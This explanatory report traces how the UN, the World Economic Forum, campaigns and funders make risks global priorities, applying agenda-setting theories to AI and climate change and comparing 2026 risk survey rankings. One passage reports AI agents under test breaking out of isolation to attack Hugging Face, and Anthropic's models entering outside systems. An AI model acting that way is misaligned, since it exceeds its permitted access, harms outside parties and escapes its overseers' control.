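# How international bodies choose and sustain priority global risks, and how AI risk competes with climate change

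## What it means for a risk to be a global priority

A global priority risk is a danger that international organisations, governments and campaigners treat as a concern for the whole world rather than one country or region. Climate change has had that status since the late 1980s, and artificial intelligence (AI) gained it in 2023. The status emerges from expert surveys, United Nations (UN) resolutions, scientific assessments, press coverage and budget decisions, which often conflict, and no single authority grants it. Much of the dispute over whether AI has displaced climate change therefore depends on what a speaker means by "risk" and "priority".

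### Global risk and existential risk

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would "negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Harm to any one of the three is enough, so a worldwide slump that killed nobody would qualify, as would a plague that left economic output intact.

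The definition does not quantify "significant", set a minimum probability or give a date by which the harm must occur. It also does not distinguish recoverable harm from permanent harm. It does not mention rights and freedoms either, but the Forum's list of 33 global risks is broader in practice and includes the erosion of human rights, labour shortages and online harms.

The United Nations (2024) defined a global risk slightly differently for its own survey, as an uncertain event or condition that would significantly harm a large portion of humanity and the planet. Unlike the World Economic Forum's definition, this one does not mention economic output. The two bodies also classify climate change differently. The Forum calls it a "structural force", a long-term shift that shapes risks but is not itself a risk, and instead lists some of its effects, such as extreme weather and the collapse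 of ice sheets. The UN lists "inaction on climate change", meaning the failure of people, governments and organisations to respond. Because the Forum asks about physical events and the UN asks about conduct, a person could consistently rate the UN's item very high and the Forum's items rather lower.

The UN and Forum definitions are closer on AI. Both cover the harmful consequences, intended or not, of advances in the technology. The UN gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. It groups AI with other "frontier technologies" in a single item, while the Forum lists AI separately. Neither definition mentions AI escaping human control, though both are broad enough to include it.

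Existential risk is a much narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To reach this definition, he sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local group or all of humanity. Intensity is either endurable, meaning the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning they die or suffer irreversible ruin. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom treated probability as a separate, third dimension.

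Climate change and AI fall in different places on this grid. Bostrom classed "moderate global warming" as an endurable risk, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable, since a conventional world war would also be endurable. Only runaway warming, which feeds on itself until the Earth comes to resemble Venus, made his list of sudden ways for intelligent life to end, and he ranked it last in a rough order of likelihood. Badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human but with mistaken goals, ranked fourth. He also included it among futures in which some successor to humanity survives but realises only a small part of what was possible, which he counted as existential catastrophes too.

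Toby Ord, another philosopher, quantified the contrast in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he gave climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing existential catastrophe within a century, but considered disasters that kill a great many people far likelier than extinction. He gave "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, about a 1 in 10 chance. The hundredfold gap is based on judgement rather than measurement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary from the same circle of researchers, suggests that such figures may be uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much research.

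The two kinds of risk can also move in opposite directions. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord broke climate damage into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon produces, and how much harm the warming does. He argued that emissions were now heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, well away from the worst pathway, on which many of the direst forecasts are based. The likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, had also narrowed from 1.5 to 4.5°C to 2.5 to 4°C. The new range left out the lowest estimates as well as the highest, and Ord did not call the emissions outlook good news. But he concluded that the existential risk had fallen, because much of it lies in the extreme cases.

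A reader of *The Precipice Revisited* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the third step had moved the other way. Climate scientists now expect serious harm at lower temperatures than they did in 2014, about a degree lower for some kinds of harm, though the reader advised some scepticism about the chart behind this. If *The Precipice Revisited* and the reader are each right about their own part of the chain, the chance of extinction from climate change may have fallen while the expected damage stayed the same or even grew.

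AI can meet the broad definition without meeting the narrow one. Large enough job losses or widespread misinformation would make it a global risk even if humans never lost control of any system. The case that it is an existential risk depends on further arguments about much more powerful machines. Someone may therefore rank AI first among threats to human survival and well below climate change among threats to people's lives and livelihoods over the next few years.

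### Four meanings of "priority"

Calling a risk a priority can mean at least four things. *Attention* is the share of news, speech and meeting time that the risk receives. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about it, whether or not they are currently paying attention to it. *Stated priority* is the place an organisation gives the risk in its rankings, speeches and declarations. *Commitment* is the money, staff, law and permanent institutions devoted to it.

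An invented case shows how they come apart. Suppose that a violent solar storm knocks out electricity across two continents for a week.

| Measure | Before the storm | One month after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: share of front-page news | under 1% | 30% | under 1% |
| Concern: people who say they are very worried | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| Stated priority: place in a UN list of 20 risks | 18th | 2nd | 9th |
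| Commitment: yearly public spending on warning and protection | $50 million | $50 million | $900 million |

Between the second and third columns, attention to solar storms collapses, concern declines and the official ranking slips, but spending rises eighteenfold. A researcher who counted only headlines would conclude that the world had forgotten solar storms, when the budgets suggest that it had only just begun to take them seriously.

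Scholars of global health tend to combine several of the four in one definition. *How integration of refugees into national health systems became a global priority* quotes Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith, who define priority as the degree to which political leaders "actively give attention to an issue" and back it with resources "commensurate with the severity of the issue". *Building a global policy agenda to prioritize preterm birth* sets out the same idea as three conditions: leaders voice sustained concern in public and in private, their organisations enact policies, and those organisations supply resources in proportion to the problem. This standard is demanding, and it helps avoid mistaking speeches for action. It is harder to apply to AI because it presupposes an agreed measure of severity. Health researchers can count deaths and years of healthy life lost, but nobody has a comparable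 count for a catastrophe that has not happened.

Even where such counts exist, the different kinds of priority do not match. *Comparing priority received by global health issues* (Parashar, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tracked tuberculosis, malaria, diarrhoeal diseases and dengue fever from 2000 to 2022 in six settings: foreign aid, the drug industry, scientific research, the news media, civil society, and the resolutions of the UN and the World Health Organization (WHO). Tuberculosis and malaria received the highest priority in most settings for most of the period. Diarrhoeal disease caused the heaviest burden of the four throughout, yet its priority in spending and clinical trials declined. Dengue remained a low priority overall, although drug companies' interest in it rose sharply. Priority only occasionally followed the size of the problem. The aid figures for diarrhoea and dengue are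 uncertain because they come from catch-all budget headings, but the mismatch does not depend on aid alone.

Formal promises deserve particular caution because governments may not follow through on them. Ghana, Mozambique and Sudan all had the WHO's guidance and technical help for ending the transmission of HIV and syphilis from mother to child. *Political prioritization of prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV and syphilis* reports that Sudan made a formal pledge but then achieved little, while Ghana and Mozambique adopted the plan and carried it out. Under the definitions above, a pledge like Sudan's states a priority and becomes a commitment only when money, staff or law follow.

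Larger dangers show the same gaps. Covid-19 dominated public life for two years, yet Ord found that spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States. There was not even the burst of panic that many people in biosecurity had expected before neglect set in. In nuclear arms control, the MacArthur Foundation had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on peace and arms reduction before it left the field. The field's funding had roughly halved by the time Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war.

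Expert judgement can shift quickly too. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that large-scale war climbed 16 places between the UN's 2024 and 2026 surveys. Pandemics and other biological risks lost more perceived importance than any other risk on the UN's list.

Surveys like these are hard to classify as either concern or stated priority, because they combine the judgements of individual respondents into a ranking published under an organisation's name. The World Economic Forum endorses the process behind its report but cautions that the results do not necessarily represent its own views or those of all its members. In 2024, the United Nations calculated a risk's "importance" from ratings of likelihood and severity, and separately asked respondents to choose the five risks on which multilateral institutions should act first. A grave risk may still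 be a poor candidate for international action, for instance because national governments are better placed to deal with it.

### Who is involved, and since when

Six kinds of body help make risks global priorities. Member states vote in UN organs such as the General Assembly, which pass resolutions and create new institutions, while secretariats prepare the reports and run the meetings. Scientific panels assess research for governments, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the model for them. The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, brings company heads together with politicians and publishes a yearly ranking of risks. Insurers price the risk of disasters, and some, such as the French company AXA, also survey experts about future dangers. Campaigns press an issue through protest, lobbying and open letters. Funders, both governments and private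 foundations, pay for research and advocacy. A few also publish their own lists of risks, such as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), which covers threats including catastrophic climate change and asteroid impacts.

The groups that contribute to these risk lists overlap. The United Nations thanked the World Economic Forum, the Global Challenges Foundation and two large reinsurers, Swiss Re and Munich Re, for taking part in consultations and reviews for its 2024 report. The insurance broker Marsh and the insurer Zurich were long-standing partners on earlier editions of the Forum's report. Agreement between two lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been compiled independently.

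Climate change has a 35-year head start over AI as an international issue. The series of high-level meetings about AI as a global danger began in 2023. Governments had discussed AI before then, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

| Date | Climate change |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Two UN agencies found the IPCC |
| 1992 | Governments adopt the UN climate convention |
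| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement |
| 2023 | First global review of progress under the Paris Agreement |
| January 2026 | Second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect |

| Date | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a public statement on extinction risk |
| July 2023 | First UN Security Council meeting on AI |
| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
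| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI |
| August 2025 | General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |

In the UN's September 2026 survey, inaction on climate change still ranked as the most important of 28 risks, and concern about AI had risen sharply.

### Crisis substitution

Because worldwide alarm about AI arose while alarm about climate change continued, some observers suspect that the two are connected. *Crisis substitution* means that one crisis takes the place of another, in this case that AI takes the place of climate change. The idea has two versions.

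The *replacement claim* is that alarm about AI is alarm about climate change under a new name, raised by the same people or for the same political ends. Evidence for or against it would have to come from the careers, funding and arguments of the people raising the alarm.

The *diversion claim* holds that work and talk on AI risk take attention, money or energy away from climate change. It does not depend on motives, since even sincere concern about AI could have that effect. Evidence for it would have to show that climate change receives less than it otherwise would have, and the answer could differ between attention, concern, stated priority and commitment. Neither claim implies the other. The same activists might move from one cause to the next without reducing support for the first, and two groups with nothing in common might still compete for the same front page or the same grant.

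## How international bodies and campaigns select a risk

Both versions of crisis substitution assume that dangers compete for a limited number of places. Political scientists and sociologists have studied that competition since the early 1970s, mostly in American domestic politics, and scholars of international organisations later borrowed their models. The best-known models all start from the observation that a grave problem can go unnoticed for decades while a lesser one fills the news, but they differ over the cause.

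### Three accounts of how issues rise and fall

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long the American public's new interest in the environment would last. He argued that attention to most domestic crises depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. This "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when interest peaks.
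2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, frighten the public. People are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a real solution would be expensive and would hurt large groups who benefit from the way things are. Much of America's smog, for instance, came from cars that millions of people wanted to keep driving.
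4. *Gradual decline.* Some people lose heart, some push a threatening thought away and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage, with the advantage of novelty.
5. *Post-problem.* Attention settles at a low level, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up at the peak mostly survive, so the problem still gets more effort than one the public never discovered.

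Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurts only a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and has no lasting power to excite the public. Climate change has the second trait, since most people benefit from cheap fossil fuel, but it fits the third poorly, because fires and floods give television new pictures every year. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, a study of news coverage of Rice's whale, cites later researchers who think climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. The whale's discovery did not set off a cycle.

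In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described many "public arenas" rather than a single public with a single mood. These arenas include newspapers, legislatures, courts, churches, research and private foundations. Each has a limited *carrying capacity*, such as the columns in a newspaper, the hearings a committee can hold or the money a foundation can give away. Claims about problems far outnumber the available slots, so the people who promote them must compete.

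Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, sets out the five principles by which arenas choose problems. A claim does better if its promoters present it dramatically and keep finding new angles, since repetition bores an audience. It also does better if it has the support of powerful political or economic interests, suits the way the arena works and touches on a wider cultural worry. A problem that wins a place in one arena spreads more easily to others. Because claims need fresh drama, most problems eventually fade or their promoters have to redefine them.

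Maratea examined whether the internet had changed this. Blogs gave claims almost unlimited space, but the scarce resource had always been readers' time, which did not grow. Readers concentrated on a few famous sites, and in 2006 almost 90% of blogs drew fewer than 100 visits a day.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied officials rather than the public. According to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to his 1984 book of that name, he drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979. His subjects worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government. Kingdon concluded that three "streams" run through government, each largely independent of the others:

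- In the *problem stream*, officials notice conditions through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes.
- In the *policy stream*, specialists circulate proposals, often for years, and the survivors are those that look workable and acceptable.
- The *politics stream* consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organised interests.

A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and people with a favourite proposal waiting try to push it through. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone can exploit them, because attention jumps to another problem. Advocates therefore need a solution before the crisis arrives. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis add that the framework is meant for ambiguous situations, in which people can understand the same problem in more than one way. AI is a good example.

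The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | What makes an issue rise | What makes it fall | Effect of a new crisis on an old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Events that alarm the public | Cost, discouragement and boredom | Hastens its decline |
| Hilgartner and Bosk | Skilled promotion, drama and powerful backers | Saturation and rivals | Pushes it out of any arena that is full |
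| Kingdon | A problem, a solution and a willing government at the same moment | The window closes | Can close its window, though success on one issue may also help a neighbouring one |

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for his cycle in government records. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 as creations, replacements or abolitions, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak in the number of changes. Defence peaked in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and the environment in the 1970s. The peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

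In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's point that institutions outlast interest, but the evidence is patchy. Transport rose only from about 17% of its total changes per decade before the peak to 19% after it. The environment, the subject of Downs's article, peaked too late for the records to cover the period afterwards.

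Covid-19 was a test of whether a new crisis pushes out old ones. Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of global health issues*, compared 2019 with 2020 in five arenas: foreign aid, the drug industry, scientific research, the news media and civil society. In one large news database, items on coronavirus rose from 1,204 to more than nine million. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease fell by 21%, but coverage of diabetes rose by 26% and of HIV/AIDS by 41%, which suggests that the space for health news is not fixed.

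Results were also mixed in the other arenas. Drug companies registered as many diabetes trials as before and slightly more for HIV/AIDS and Alzheimer's. Trials without industry funding fell for all three diseases, with an 18% drop for HIV/AIDS. Donor governments provided about $12 billion for Covid-19 in developing countries, of which $7 billion was new money and $5 billion was diverted from other purposes.

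Carrying capacity evidently grows in an emergency, at least for causes related to it. Some of the extra diabetes coverage was probably about Covid-19, which is more dangerous for diabetics, and a keyword count cannot separate those stories from coverage of diabetes itself. Smith and colleagues also followed only three other diseases for a single year.

### Why graver problems can lose

In 2019 HIV/AIDS received $9.5 billion of the world's $41 billion in health aid, according to the figures Smith and colleagues used. The budget category that includes diabetes and Alzheimer's disease received $730 million, although diabetes and dementia together killed about four times as many people as HIV/AIDS. Part of this gap is justified, because HIV drugs keep alive many people who would otherwise appear in the death count, and aid goes to poor countries, where HIV does most of its damage. But childhood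 pneumonia, diarrhoea and measles also do most of their damage in poor countries, and they get less money and news coverage than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria despite imposing a heavier burden.

Jeremy Shiffman has studied such mismatches for two decades. In *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives* (2007), he and Stephanie Smith proposed four groups of causes: the strength of the people and organisations promoting an issue, the ideas they use to portray it, the political context, and the characteristics of the issue itself. The last group includes how severe the problem is, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a cheap and effective remedy exists.

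They tested the framework on the campaign against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which began in 1987. They searched archives and interviewed participants to reconstruct the sequence of decisions. At the time about half a million women were dying each year, yet after twenty years the campaign was still at an early stage. Its members had disagreed for years about whether to train traditional birth attendants or concentrate on emergency care in hospitals. No single institution led the campaign. Maternal deaths were hard to count in the countries where most of them occurred, so campaigners could not easily show progress, and the women at risk had little political power.

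A single case cannot show which of these handicaps mattered most. Shiffman and several colleagues later compared networks working on pairs of similar problems, such as tobacco and alcohol, tuberculosis and pneumonia, and maternal and newborn deaths. Tobacco and alcohol both cause millions of deaths and have powerful industries behind them, but governments adopted a treaty on tobacco in 2003 and have none on alcohol. Opponents of tobacco could agree that no amount of smoking was safe and that the industry was the adversary. Alcohol campaigners started later and had to deal with a product that many people, including many officials, enjoy in moderation.

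Shiffman's evidence consists mainly of interviews and documents, and people who took part in a campaign may overrate the effect of their own quarrels and tactics. Still, his work helps explain why two similarly serious problems can receive such different levels of attention over time, which Downs's cycle does not. If advocates cannot agree on what the problem is or what to ask for, a dramatic event may help them little.

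### Who sets the agenda inside international organisations

An international organisation is also an arena in Hilgartner and Bosk's sense, but it has formal rules about who may propose an agenda item. Member states have the strongest claim to do so. The UN Security Council has five permanent and ten elected members, and nine votes are enough to add an item to its agenda. Permanent members can veto a resolution, but not a procedural decision like this one.

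The most careful research on international agendas is about the Council, partly because researchers can compare the wars it discussed with those it did not. *Selective Attention* examined which armed conflicts the Council deliberated on from 1989 to 2019. Conflicts with many military or civilian deaths were more likely to reach it. Permanent members differed in how readily they involved the Council when their own interests were at stake. Conflicts that divided the members were more likely than others to get on the agenda, contrary to the usual view, so a disagreement that prevents action can apparently still be a reason to meet.

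Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed*, studied how long civil conflicts take to reach the UN Security Council's agenda. They used survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, to estimate how various factors speed up or slow down a conflict's entry onto the agenda. The method can also include conflicts that never reach it. Some conflicts took days to reach the agenda, while others took decades. The permanent members' interests mattered but did not decide the outcome.

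States care about these placements even when no action follows. Binder and Golub recount that some UN members objected loudly when the Council tried to make it easier to delete old items from its formal list.

Wars are a favourable case for the view that severity affects which problems international bodies take up, because the deaths are visible and the Council exists to deal with war. Neither condition holds for a danger that lies mostly in the future.

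Chairs have a less visible kind of power. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, notes that every multilateral negotiation has a chair with a mandate to manage the agenda, structure the discussion and broker agreements. Researchers disagree about how much power this gives the president of the Security Council, a position that rotates monthly. Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* emphasises that the president can keep a resolution off the agenda, so that nobody has to veto it, and that elected members also affect what the Council discusses. Finke, in *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, argues that a month is too short for the president to influence anything but urgent resolutions.

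A one-month presidency of the UN Security Council is still long enough to introduce a new subject. Britain was president when the Council first debated climate change, in April 2007, and when it held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023.

Secretariats have no vote, but they can campaign in public, and the Secretary-General may bring a threat to peace before the Security Council on his own authority. Expert bodies supply agreed evidence that something is wrong, which Kingdon's problem stream depends on. Governments also have some control over these bodies. They approve the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line, and member states voted to create the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

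### Gatekeepers and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Most people who want to put a new danger on the international agenda run small organisations or work at universities, and they need a larger group to adopt their cause. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this stage, which earlier researchers had largely missed because they studied campaigns that already existed.

In *Setting the Advocacy Agenda* (2007), Carpenter asked why human rights organisations had paid so little attention to children born of wartime rape, although many of these children faced rejection and violence. The issue overlapped with the work of groups focused on child protection and groups focused on sexual violence, but neither adopted it.

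Carpenter and three colleagues then held focus groups with practitioners from organisations working on human security, and reported the results in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). Participants named five kinds of influence on whether their organisations took up an issue: the qualities of the person proposing it, the qualities of the organisation considering it, the political context, the nature of the issue, and relations among organisations in the network. When they assessed specific proposals, they returned most consistently to the nature of the issue and relations among organisations, asking whether another group already owned the subject, whether allies would join and whether the issue would disrupt existing work.

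A few well-connected organisations therefore act as *gatekeepers*. Smaller groups look to them to learn which causes are serious, and a cause they reject can stay obscure for years. Focus groups record how practitioners explain their choices, which may differ from how they actually choose. Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) partly addresses this problem by following particular campaigners as they tried to persuade the gatekeepers. One of its cases was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

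In 2009 a handful of academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The major arms-control groups did not take up their cause for about three years. Robotic weapons had no known victims whose stories a campaign could tell, and the subject sounded like science fiction. Many of the groups were also busy with a treaty on cluster munitions, which governments had adopted in 2008.

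The decisive change came in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took up the cause of banning killer robots. It had helped lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, so other groups trusted its judgement about weapons. Personal ties also helped, because Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, pressed for a ban, and her husband, Stephen Goose, ran the arms division at Human Rights Watch. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before any army used them widely, was an encouraging precedent.

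In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched in London the following April. By November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, had agreed to discuss the subject. The French ambassador who chaired their meeting had proposed the mandate. The cause had gone three years without a gatekeeper's support, then reached a UN forum within about a year of gaining it. No autonomous weapon had caused a disaster in the meantime, so Carpenter's account of gatekeepers explains the speed more easily than Downs's alarmed discovery does.

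Getting autonomous weapons onto the agenda did not produce a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, they wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, and more than 100 states favoured a new law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

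The talks ended on 21 November. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, again by consensus and with no guarantee that it would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia.

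Kingdon's scheme describes the deadlock well. Campaigners have defined a problem and several states have drafted a solution, but the politics stream in this forum includes the military powers that most want the weapons. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns got past the same deadlock by moving negotiations outside the convention. Both campaigns won treaties, but Russia, the United States and China joined neither.

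### The AI warnings that failed and those that succeeded

People warned that AI could endanger humanity long before the summits on it. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the existential risks in 2002 and published a bestselling book on it in 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, which thousands of people signed. Newspapers covered all this, yet no government called an international meeting about it. Since the argument already had famous supporters by then, neither the argument nor their support can be what changed in 2023.

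The most obvious change was in the problem stream. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ministers and journalists could try it for themselves. The 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at Go had also been dramatic and drawn a huge audience, but few viewers could connect a board game with their own lives or with a law they might want.

The policy stream also contained more proposals than before. In 2015 the open letter's signatories mostly wanted more research. By 2023 specialists were circulating proposals that governments could adopt, such as testing powerful models before release, licensing their developers, or founding a scientific panel like the one on climate. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021 and could add rules for the new systems to the text under negotiation.

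Political conditions were also favourable. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted a leading international role for his country and offered to host a summit. Company heads were asking the US Congress for regulation, which gave the cause the economic backing that Hilgartner and Bosk consider an advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and that month he and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the short statement on extinction risk. In Carpenter's terms, central members of the network were now vouching for a claim that had started at its edge.

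Shiffman's framework explains this case less well. AI had almost none of the features he associates with success. Nobody could count its victims or measure its severity, and its critics disagreed, as they still do, about whether to worry about extinction or present harms. The prominence of the people warning about AI may have made up for the weak evidence, but all of these accounts are flexible enough to explain a success after it has happened. One case is not enough to decide between them.

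Downs's sequence also fits 2023 awkwardly. He expected public alarm to push politicians to act, but governments organised their first AI summit without much public pressure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that people mostly reacted to AI with astonishment in the spring of 2023, and that there was no public backlash for Hinton's warning to build on. Large-scale political pressure came three years later.

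Two kinds of event brought it about in the summer of 2026. The first was a series of intrusions by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's own models had entered real outside systems during tests.

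These incidents gave AI risk a concrete case, which it had lacked in 2023, of machines doing what their makers had not intended. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter after the July escape, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

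The second event was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September. He wrote in a public post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about one million in its first two days. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, and Coxon's message was not new.

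Part of the difference was how Coxon's colleagues responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two other safety researchers at the company supported Coxon's account.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to the audience. In February and March, for the first time, a majority of Americans opposed the data centres that run AI, and by September polls put opposition to a local one at 71% or higher. Local resistance had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. People who were angry about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe that the industry was reckless in other ways. This would be an example of Hilgartner and Bosk's fifth principle, in which a claim benefits from a wider worry it did not create.

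Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can start from accidents, such as which large account shares a post first, and they spread true claims as readily as false ones. If a cascade spread the post, its reach is no evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike.

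The timing does not settle the matter, because Coxon's post came at the end of a summer of reported break-ins and after six months of growing hostility to data centres. Either could have made people more receptive to the post, and a cascade could then have amplified the response. A weakness in Lichtenberg's account is that he barely mentions the break-ins, which are the most obvious difference between Sharma's case in February and Coxon's in September.

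Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI, and that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, *Reason*, 2026). They were all acting in national politics, where a single legislator can introduce a bill. Ten weeks later, the same alarm was not enough to start negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where every government had to agree.

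## How risk rankings are made and where they put AI and climate

Whether AI ranked above climate change as a global danger in 2026 depended on the survey. The United Nations, the World Economic Forum and the insurer AXA all published rankings that year, and AI came as high as 1st and as low as 30th. All three rankings come from *risk perception surveys*, in which chosen respondents rate dangers, so they measure judgement rather than the dangers themselves.

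### How the three surveys work

The UN began with more than 100 candidate risks, most of which appeared in the 40 or so risk reports that its staff reviewed. It cut the list to 28 through consultations and "red team" exercises, in which people look for flaws in a plan. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries answered the first survey in 2024, according to the United Nations, and 1,300 people in 155 countries answered the second. They came from governments, business, universities, civil society and international organisations.

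Respondents judged how likely each risk was, how severe it would be, how soon it might arrive and how ready multilateral institutions were to deal with it. The *importance* score combines likelihood and severity, and a separate *imminence* ranking is based on the answers about timing.

The World Economic Forum surveyed its network of company heads, academics, officials and campaigners between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, after removing duplicates and responses that took less than two minutes. It ranks its 33 risks by two methods. For the year ahead, each respondent picks the one risk they think most likely to cause a global crisis, and the Forum counts the votes. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents rate the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum takes a simple average. They do not rate likelihood separately.

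The polling company Ipsos runs AXA's survey. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes the respondents as 3,595 "experts" in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18. The public sample reflects each country's mix of ages, sexes and occupations. Both groups work from a list of 25 risks. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) describes the task as ranking ten of them by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years.

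| | UN | World Economic Forum | AXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,300 | 1,302 | 3,595 experts and 23,000 members of the public (2025) |
| Risks on the list | 28 | 33 | 25 (2025) |
| Task | Rate likelihood and severity | Pick one risk for the year ahead; rate severity for longer periods | Rank ten risks by impact on society |
| Time horizon | Respondents estimate it | One, two and ten years | Five to ten years |
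| AI item | AI together with other frontier technologies | AI alone | AI together with big data |
| Climate item | Inaction on climate change | Several effects, such as extreme weather | Climate change |

### What they found in 2026

| Ranking | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| UN, importance | Up sharply since 2024, when it was 17th | 1st |
| World Economic Forum, crisis in 2026 | 8th | 3rd (extreme weather) |
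| World Economic Forum, severity over two years | 30th | 4th (extreme weather) |
| World Economic Forum, severity over ten years | 5th | 1st (extreme weather) |
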